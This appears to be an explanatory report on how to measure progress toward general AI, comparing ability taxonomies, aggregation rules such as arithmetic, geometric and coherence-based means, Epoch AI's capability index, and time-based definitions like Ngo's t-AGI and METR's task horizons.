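1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks, with several formats for each faculty and a range of difficulty for people. The tasks should be "held out", meaning that testers keep them private so that no system can learn the answers in training. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
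3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the result with three hypothetical systems. One falls below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, so it would probably struggle with some real work. Another beats the median on all ten and should do well in many settings. The strongest reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, which would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

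Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do so. Human abilities tend to be correlated, which raises the share, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be only about 9%. A system that beat the median on all ten would therefore be more consistent than most of the people in the comparison.

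Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a full profile of a real system. One obstacle is a shortage of tests. Mineault looked at the 37 benchmarks that companies reported when they launched Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Almost all tested abilities such as planning and logical reasoning, while very few tested cognitive flexibility, social reasoning or lifelong learning.

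To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Entrants had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. zxsimon's blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, which won the executive functions prize. In one of its games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, and it kept building even after its output described this as a critical mistake.

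Turn Bench exposes a real weakness, but only five people tried it. They found the games trivial, but five people are too few to establish a distribution of human scores on which to place a system. In another new test, *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) measures how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, but states that the result is not a validated scale of metacognition.

Google DeepMind launched its latest test, Humanity's First Exam, on November 24, 2026. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it checks whether models can answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that it has 544 prompts covering 20 basic capabilities, such as counting and following directions. The prompts come in groups of four,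 each with an original question and three variations. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The capabilities tested differ from the ten faculties, but the test addresses Burnell and colleagues' concern that a system may give very different answers when it attempts the same task twice. A profile based on one attempt per task could hide this inconsistency.

### Which people?

The level matrix counts only adults who have the relevant skill, while the sample Burnell and colleagues propose includes people who lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues use a standard of mastery, which a grader applies without testing a sample of people.

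The choice can change a system's level completely. Suppose that a system gets 60 out of 100 on a calculus test. Adults with at least an upper secondary education average 30, with a standard deviation of 20, because many never studied calculus or have forgotten it. Adults who use calculus at work average 70, with a standard deviation of 10. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the results are:

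| Framework | Result in calculus | Result if every ability looked like this |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's cognitive framework | Better than 93% of the sample | Far above the median on all ten faculties |
| Level matrix | Better than 16% of skilled adults | Emerging AGI, the level of 2023's chatbots |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Perhaps one of the two points for calculus | An AGI score of about 50% |

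All the rows describe the same system. One forecaster could correctly say that AI had overtaken most people at everything, another that it was halfway to AGI, and a third that it was still at the lowest level of AGI.

The gap is largest for specialised knowledge and much smaller for skills that nearly everyone has, such as recognising speech, because the adults with those skills are almost the same people as the general sample. The representative sample is therefore a poor choice for forecasts about professional work, since employers compare an AI accountant with accountants. It is better for testing whether AI has the ordinary abilities that people share, which is closer to Burnell and colleagues' question.

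### Human categories and machine abilities

One objection to both frameworks is that they sort machine abilities into human categories. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll domains come from correlations between people's test scores, so they describe how abilities vary among people, and AI systems need not vary in the same way.

A test can also measure one thing in people and another in machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices uses visual puzzles to test reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were described in text instead of shown as images. A low score on the images therefore suggested poor vision more than poor reasoning. Similarly, models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when an engineer enlarged them without changing the logic, a change a person would hardly notice.

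Some machine abilities have no human equivalent. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues count this as a form of perception and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human categories by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and expect AI to develop abilities that do not fit it. They judge what a system achieves regardless of how it does so. For example, they avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term because that division may be peculiar to brains. The objection therefore applies less to their taxonomy than to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which divides memory into three domains together worth 30 points.

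These replies work if the question is whether AI can do everything people can, because a list of human abilities is then the right one to use, however the machine works inside. They are weaker if the aim is to predict how a system will perform at work. Decades of research link people's test scores to professional success, but, as zxsimon points out, little comparable evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish the connection.

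Mineault describes a suggestive case in which the researchers asked late-2025 models for a web app to practise three chess endgames. The models wrote competent code but often included impossible positions, even though the code already loaded a chess library that could have checked them. Mineault's explanation, weak metacognition, is plausible, but naming the weak faculty after a failure is much easier than predicting the failure from a test score.

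### Tools and workarounds

The frameworks disagree most about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. A model with no long-term memory can reread a huge amount of text each time, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. They argue that these workarounds make a system look more general than it is. Rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Searching a database does not give a model lasting memories of its own experience.

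Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, so testers may be unable to isolate the model, and a score for the model alone would not describe what people use. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the web during a history test, the test shows how well it searches, not what it remembers. Crediting the model for the result is a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

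For forecasts of what AI will be able to do in practice, testing the whole system, including its tools, seems right. An employer does not care whether an assistant remembers a client's preferences in its weights or in a file. The warning about workarounds is still useful because it identifies where a short test would overstate a system's ability. But testers can address that with a longer test instead of a rule against tools. If rereading and note-taking break down over several weeks, a memory test that lasts several weeks will reveal it.

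## Rules for turning an uneven profile into one level

The frameworks of Hendrycks and Burnell each give a system ten scores, but a forecast usually needs one number or level. An aggregation rule converts the ten scores into one result. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, Google DeepMind's level matrix assigns levels by performance on "most" tasks, and Legg's test for minimal AGI requires a pass on every task. These rules can rank the same two systems in different orders.

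The rules differ mainly in compensability, meaning how far they let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A grade average is compensatory because a good mark in history offsets a bad one in chemistry, whereas a driving test is not, since a driver who runs a red light fails however well they park.

### Five rules and two systems

Two hypothetical systems have scores from 0 to 1 in ten domains. System A scores 0.9 in seven domains, 0.5 in two and 0 in one. System B scores 0.7 in all ten. In the formulas, s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. The results for A and B use equal weights.

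| Rule | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | The smallest of s₁ to sₙ | 0 | 0.70 |
| Share above a threshold t | Number of scores above t, divided by n | 70% for t = 0.8 | 0% for t = 0.8 |
| Generalised mean | ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p) | Depends on p | 0.70 for every p |

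The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, meaning that a gain of 0.1 in one domain cancels a loss of 0.1 in any other domain of equal weight, even if the loss reduces the score there to zero. A's lead also depends on the weights. If the domain where A scores zero counted for 14% of the total instead of 10%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally, B would be ahead. No choice of weights is neutral, so some testers choose them for a particular purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weighted set of capabilities.

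The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so halving one score cancels doubling another, and a single zero makes the mean zero whatever the other scores are. Suppose a job has ten steps, each drawing on a different domain, and treat the scores as independent chances of success. The chance of finishing is the product of all ten scores, which is 0 for A and 2.8% for B. The geometric mean is the tenth root of that product. But which system is better depends on which abilities a task combines. If a job needs only two of A's strong domains, A finishes it 81% of the time and B 49%.

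The minimum allows no compensation at all, so a system's score rises only when its weakest ability improves. Legg's test works this way.

The share above a threshold doesn't reflect how far each score is from it. A's zero lowers its share no more than a 0.79 would, and B's share is 0% even though it is only 0.1 short in every domain. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 reverses the ranking, with 70% for A and 100% for B. This rule can also make steady progress look sudden. If B improved at the same rate in every domain, its share would stay at 0% until it jumped to 100%, while the share of an uneven system with the same average progress would rise in steps.

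The generalised mean includes several of the other rules as special cases. It is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores more heavily than the geometric mean. Lowering p gives more weight to gains in weak domains relative to gains in strong ones. If a system scores 0.3 in one domain and 0.9 in another, a small gain in either raises the mean equally at p = 1. At p = 0, a gain in the weak domain raises the mean three times as much as the same gain in the strong domain, and at p = −1 nine times as much.

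A leads B only when p is above about 0.75, so even a mild penalty for unevenness removes the lead A has on the arithmetic mean.

### "Most tasks" as a rule

In the level matrix, a system's level is the highest one it reaches on "most" tasks. For A and B, if each domain counts as one task and each score as a percentile among skilled adults, 0.9 is Expert, and 0.5 and 0.7 are Competent. A's zero is at best Emerging.

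| Share of tasks required | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | Competent |
| 90% | Competent | Competent |
| 100% | Emerging at best | Competent |

Whether A ranks above, level with or below B depends only on the meaning of "most". Requiring 50% of tasks gives roughly the level of the median task, while requiring 100% gives the minimum. Morris and colleagues expect a very high share, which would put their matrix close to the minimum and let strengths offset weaknesses much less than the score out of 100 does. If A became superhuman in its seven strong domains, its arithmetic mean would rise, but at a required share of 90% A would still be Competent.

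### Averaging over many degrees of compensability

Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the arithmetic mean gives too high a score to systems with serious gaps. The paper proposes calculating the generalised mean at every value of the exponent p from −1 to 1 and averaging the results, which is the same as taking half the area under the curve of the mean plotted against p. It replaces each zero score with one millionth so that the formula still works.

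The table shows Fourati's results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, based on the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, along with the same calculation for systems A and B. All figures are percentages. (Fourati starts from 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the total given earlier.)

| System | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
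| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| System A | 73 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 31 |
| System B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The stricter rule lowers GPT-5's score from more than halfway to AGI to less than a quarter of the way. It also increases GPT-5's relative lead over GPT-4, from about twice the score to more than three times, so a stricter rule does not necessarily make progress look slower.

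Fourati defends the stricter rule by arguing that abilities depend on one another. In people, limits on working memory can hold back reasoning, and the weakest component often limits a complex engineered system. This argument is reasonable but weaker than it seems, because if poor memory holds back a system's reasoning, its reasoning score should already be lower, which lowers the arithmetic mean too. IQ tests also usually add up the scores on their parts.

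The coherence score also depends heavily on the number that the formula substitutes for a score of zero. GPT-5 has one zero, in long-term memory storage. If the formula used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 39 without any change in the model. Fourati simulates a better model by raising only the memory score, from 0 to 30. This adds three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. More than half of that increase comes from the first percentage point of memory, a difference that someone grading by hand could hardly detect.

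Rules that penalise zeros are also sensitive to how finely the list divides abilities. GPT-5 scored about 60% in auditory processing because it was good at recognising speech and fairly good with voices, but it scored zero for rhythm, music and sounds within words. When Fourati takes a geometric mean inside that domain, the 60% drops to nearly nothing. Fourati concludes that even 24 is an upper limit on GPT-5's general competence. It seems better to conclude that almost every system and almost every person will have a zero somewhere if the list is split finely enough.

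The choice of rule can also change how real models rank. Fourati's other example uses scores on 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation report on Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, by 58.2 to 56.5, but loses on the geometric mean, by 39.7 to 42.3. The reversal comes from a single test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric mean too, by 46 to 43.

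As supporting evidence, Fourati notes that GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is close to the 10% and 18% that two versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But there is no reason why percentages on such different scales should agree, and Fourati's other example, Gemini 3 Pro, has a coherence score of 67 and an ARC-AGI-2 score of only 31.

### Fitting one hidden ability to many benchmarks

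All these rules assume that every system has been tested on the same benchmarks. In practice, developers and testers run each model on only some benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. A simple average would give a model a higher score if it wasn't tested on the hard ones.

Schools face the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to AI. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and treats each benchmark roughly like one exam question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

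expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

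Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, which is enough because the benchmarks have models in common. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, so models that have taken only one of the tests can also be compared.

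Only the difference between a model's capability, C, and a benchmark's difficulty, D, affects the expected score, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To be rated, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment, because a score near either end is weak evidence of how capable a model is.

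The index is compensatory, though its formula does not make this obvious. Suppose systems A and B took ten benchmarks of identical difficulty and slope. The original paper's fitting method would give each system the expected score that minimises its squared errors, which is the arithmetic mean apart from a small statistical correction. A would again rank above B, and its zero would appear only as one very large error. When slopes differ, steep benchmarks near a model's level influence its result most. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions were the same.

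### When one dimension fits poorly

One number describes existing models surprisingly well, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, even in a different field. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. In Ho and colleagues' work, the fitted values explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

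The remaining errors have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The largest component captured about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every major benchmark. The second, which was only borderline significant, represented being good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

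Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. "Claudiness" is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The difference matters for forecasts because, in a contingent world, the index would become a worse summary as soon as developers stopped spending on some abilities, even if the others kept improving.

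A good statistical fit also does not show that AI is general. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to their number. An ability that every model lacks cannot affect those correlations. A benchmark for long-term memory storage, for example, would not have distinguished GPT-4 from GPT-5, so a fitted index could have risen steadily while this gap kept the minimum score at zero.

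The fit gets worse when the comparison includes people, because no single order of difficulty suits both people and models. Most adults find many visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. The ECI is therefore much better for comparing models with each other than for judging when AI reaches human level.

Using several dimensions would help but require much more data. *ADELE technical blog* describes an approach that rates tasks on 18 kinds of demand and uses the ratings to build a capability profile for each model. Epoch AI's simpler approach uses separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to show whether a model is unusually strong in one area. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score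 of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, however, these indexes cannot show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering over the long term, because the method scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The cybersecurity index also shows how much a "general" index can leave out. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build it because the general ECI included almost none on cybersecurity. Someone following only the ECI would have learned little about the hacking ability that led OpenAI to restrict work on GPT-6 Astra.

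Small differences in score call for caution even when a single dimension fits the profile well. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warn that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise. A one-point lead may therefore reflect differences in how the models were tested.

### Whether any scale has equal units

People use these indexes to rank models, but also to claim that the pace of progress has doubled or that one release was a bigger improvement than another. These last two claims need a scale with equal units, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature.

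Epoch AI says the ECI is such a scale. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. For example, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task AI could complete.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. Lewis starts from two gaps, one between a test score and the ability it is meant to measure, and another between that ability and what people care about. A loose relationship across both gaps is enough to rank two systems. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. But it would be absurd to say that the first is 50% better, because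 that would require an almost exact relationship across both gaps, which no AI test has.

Item response theory does not solve this, because the ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve in its formula. On that curve, going from 80% to 95% on a benchmark takes about 2.5 times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 65%. On a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, the two gains would be equal. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and Lewis notes that both fitted the data about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

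Lewis considers this a minor problem, since either curve gives a similar overall picture. The larger problem is the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. There is little reason to expect this of benchmarks as different as chess puzzles and science questions. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the data still determine roughly which models are better, but no longer by how much.

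This could affect Ho and colleagues' finding that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024, at 0.69 units a year on the index's original scale instead of 0.35. Lewis suggests that the tests may explain part of the speed-up. Newer benchmarks tend to have steeper slopes, and many of them reward the step-by-step reasoning that newer models are especially good at. The index may therefore have come to favour those models' strengths.

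Lewis calls the analysis far from conclusive, because the pattern would look the same if the benchmarks had changed and the index had correctly adjusted for the change. Another reason for caution about the speed-up is that when Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

People's impressions of particular models do not settle the matter either. On the original index, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people had felt that the earlier gap was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the estimates for the oldest models rest on too little data. Lewis attributes the sizes of the gaps to the statistical model's assumptions and says they were never likely to match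 what people felt.

Readers who replied to Lewis mostly accepted the argument but disputed how much it matters. One said that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees. Another pointed out that even temperature was hard to measure, since different kinds of thermometer agree only at the points where their makers calibrate them to agree. Engineers cope by choosing an outcome they care about, building a model to predict it from what they can measure, and checking the model repeatedly. A third reader, who runs a regular panel assessment of AI, avoids capability units by publishing the panel's estimate of how likely AI is to be close to a stated threshold, but conceded that defining the threshold raises the same difficulty.

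Lewis also grants that some scales are clearly worse than others. Raising every ECI score to the 250th power would keep the models in the same order, but nobody would think the result was a better measure of capability. But the fact that ECI is better than such an absurd scale is far from enough to show that its units are equal.

Lewis seems right about claims such as "twice as fast", but the problem is less serious for forecasting. A forecast that the best model's ECI will pass a certain value by the end of 2027 needs a published number and a fixed method, not equal units. The reason to care about that value has to come from evidence about what models at that level can do.

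The argument is a bigger problem for the averages, which add or multiply scores from different domains as if 0.1 in mathematics were the same amount as 0.1 in memory. Suppose we take the square root of every score for systems A and B. Any two scores keep their order, so by Lewis's reasoning the new scale may be just as legitimate as the old one. But B now overtakes A, with an average of 0.84 to A's 0.81. The minimum and the "most tasks" rule give the same ranking as before, provided that the thresholds move with the scores.

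### Choosing a rule for the question

The minimum is the best guide to whether AI can do a whole job without help, because one missing ability can be a bottleneck that stops all the work. But the minimum should cover only the abilities the job needs. An AI that replaces a translator does not need to recognise musical rhythms, and including that ability would make the forecast date too late.

The share of tasks on which AI scores above a threshold is a better measure of how much work it could take over. A company can give AI the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people, so failure on one task need not stop AI from doing the others. Weighting each task by the hours people spend on it would be more informative than simply counting tasks.

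The ECI is the best of these tools for comparing models released years apart, because it works even when the models took different tests or some benchmarks have become too easy. The arithmetic mean summarizes breadth reasonably well if every system took the same tests and the lowest score is shown beside it. The coherence score is more useful as a measure of unevenness than as a percentage of the way to AGI. System A drops from 73 on the mean to 31 on coherence, which reveals a serious gap that System B, with 70 on both, does not have.

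Anyone announcing that AI has reached some level of AGI should use the "most tasks" rule and fix the task list and the required percentage beforehand. For the level matrix, a threshold of 90% would be closer than 50% to what Morris and colleagues intend.

For dangerous abilities, the relevant number is a system's highest score among those abilities, and any rule that rewards balance is wrong. This maximum is the limit of the generalised mean as p rises towards infinity, where weaknesses no longer count.

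## Defining generality by how long a task takes a person

The rules in the previous section all require a list of abilities and a decision about how to weigh them. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, suggested grading AI by a property all tasks share, the time they take a person. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. AGI then becomes a matter of degree, and a forecaster can ask when t will reach an hour, a day or a month.

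### What a t-AGI can do

Ngo gives examples for six values of t:

| t | Tasks on which the system would beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia questions, recognising objects in a picture, spotting an ungrammatical sentence |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, looking up a fact |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion |
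| 1 day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Every row requires better performance than the median expert, but the tasks get longer from one row to the next. Google DeepMind's level matrix instead raises the required percentile and does not use task length as a criterion.

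Ngo stops at a year because few projects take people longer. Some do, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but Ngo thinks people can almost always split these into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole.

Ngo chose experts for comparison because laypeople have hardly any experience of most tasks. For example, beating "most humans" at programming means little, because most humans can't program. He doubts that the experts' exact skill level matters much.

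The time limit applies only to the people. An AI may run for any length of time and in any number of copies. Ngo suggests that a more principled version would measure the share of the world's computing power the AI needs, but he expects that an AI able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share. Later evidence mostly supports him. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that more than 80% of AI agents' successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

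For superhuman systems, Ngo extends the idea to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He pictures superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity cooperating for a year. As one reader pointed out, nobody could run that comparison, though a comparison with five people working together for a day would be feasible. The extension also raises the standard, because even a (t,1)-AGI must beat every individual, not just most experts.

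"Most" is as vague here as in the level matrix. One reader asked what share of experts a system must beat and on what share of tasks, and another took both to be 50%.

A less obvious gap is that a system could pass at a long t while failing at a short one. Each t has its own tasks, because the comparison only makes sense for tasks that people can do in roughly that time. No expert could write an operating system in one second, for example. In late 2025, AI was completing software tasks that take people hours, but it still had trouble with Legg's line-counting example, which takes seconds. The simplest fix is to require a t-AGI to pass at every length up to t.

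### Why longer tasks should be harder

Ngo's main reason is that coherence over time, or staying on course through many steps, is very hard. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

Long tasks pose an extra difficulty for language models, because the longer the models work, the less their situation resembles their training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power, and each attempt takes longer, so developers collect less data.

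Ngo's weakest argument is that people still struggle with coherence even though evolution presumably selected strongly for it. One reader replied that people have had the tools of abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, which gave evolution little time to improve the planning that a month-long project needs.

The evidence from AI agents is better. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. On the paper's software tasks, the logarithm of the time people took explained about 80% of the variation in agents' success rates.

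Longer tasks are not always harder, though. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) includes tests of models on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos of under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps than a question about a short one. If so, the exception fits Ngo's reasoning, since hours are only a rough proxy for the number of steps that depend on one another. For the same reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

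### Hard cases

Some tasks take an expert a second only because of years of preparation. The researcher Steven Byrnes made this point in a comment on Ngo's post. He said the string theorist Ed Witten could instantly answer many questions that were far beyond any AI. Byrnes had once helped design a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and after a month or two of puzzling over it, he could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser. He preferred to ask how long it would take to train a person to do the task if they had already read the entire internet.

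Ngo replied that designing the lidar is a one-month task, so it needs a 1-month AGI. He thought it would be unfair to test an AI only on the questions that one expert has studied, and said GPT-4 would probably know plenty about lidar in general that the expert didn't. He also objected to measuring training time, because a new graduate could finish a long video game or spend a month planning an event without any training, and the AI of 2023 could do neither.

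Ngo's reply works, but it assumes that general training happens before the clock starts and study for the particular project happens after, a rule his definition leaves out. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of software fixes both to the people who maintained the code and to skilled contractors who were new to it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so its length depends almost entirely on how well the person already knows the code.

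Byrnes also doubted that tasks of equal length are equally hard for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, and he thought AI might soon manage it. Inventing a new lidar might also take a month, but he thought language models would never be able to do it without new algorithms.

Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise predict. He also thought Byrnes was underestimating how hard the book task was. An AI might soon write a passable summary, but beating a median expert's month of work would take much longer, because the expert would explore many connected ideas.

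Ngo is right about the summary. His prediction that AI will become able to do the tasks at around the same time is harder to assess because he gives no figure, but METR's comparison of domains provides a rough one. In early 2025, AI could handle software, maths and science tasks 40 to 100 times as long as the tasks it could do by looking at a screen and clicking, which put its computer use about two years behind. A two-year gap is small compared with decades, but it is a large error in a forecast of when t will reach one hour.

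Ngo's one-year limit leaves out learning a profession. Another reader pointed out that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes years, so a system might do every existing job and still be unable to learn a new one. Splitting the training into shorter tasks doesn't help, because nobody can do the third year of medical school without the first two.

The objection is fair, but it is weaker if the one-year tasks include learning. Ngo's shorter examples already include it, since a 1-month AGI must become proficient in new fields. A system that learned as much in a year as a good medical student would probably keep learning in the second year. The main risk is that testers will leave learning out because it is slow and expensive to test.

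One reader argued that undergraduate-level reasoning at enormous speed might amount to a 1-year mathematician but not a 50-year one, because the difficulty is often in finding the right way to split up a problem. Fermat's Last Theorem looks divisible now that Andrew Wiles has proved it, but he needed about seven years to find the proof. Ngo could reply that any number of copies of an AI could each try a different decomposition for a year, but that would only work if a year were long enough to tell a promising decomposition from a hopeless one. The reader seems to be right that for some problems it isn't.

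### How a t-AGI differs from a time horizon

METR defines a system's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes with a stated probability. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of judging AI by how long tasks take people, but warn that a 1-month horizon on their software tasks is not the same as 1-month AGI.

| | t-AGI | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
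| What the AI must do | Beat most experts | Complete the task to a set standard, usually 50% of the time |
| Which tasks count | Most cognitive tasks | Mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| What the time means | A limit on the experts | How long successful people actually took |

Beating experts can be easier than completing the task, because experts fail too. On METR's longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for these people, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme gave people reasons to quit early. Even so, a system could fail most eight-hour tasks and still do better than most of the people who attempted them.

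How each scale treats time matters most for very hard problems. METR ignores failed attempts when it sets a task's length, so it would count Fermat's Last Theorem as a seven-year task. On Ngo's scale, a 7-year AGI need not prove the theorem, because most mathematicians would not prove it in seven years. Ngo's scale more or less stops at a year, while Kwa and colleagues note that on METR's, an AGI able to complete every task experts can would have an infinite horizon.

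A system can have a long horizon on some tasks and still have a small t, because horizons differ between kinds of task. In early 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 100 minutes on METR's software tasks. Their horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about 1 to 2.5 minutes. If 70% of cognitive tasks were like visual computer use and 30% like software, a model with a 100-minute software horizon would be roughly a 1- or 2-minute AGI.

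Horizons have grown greatly since then, but the mismatch remains. In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

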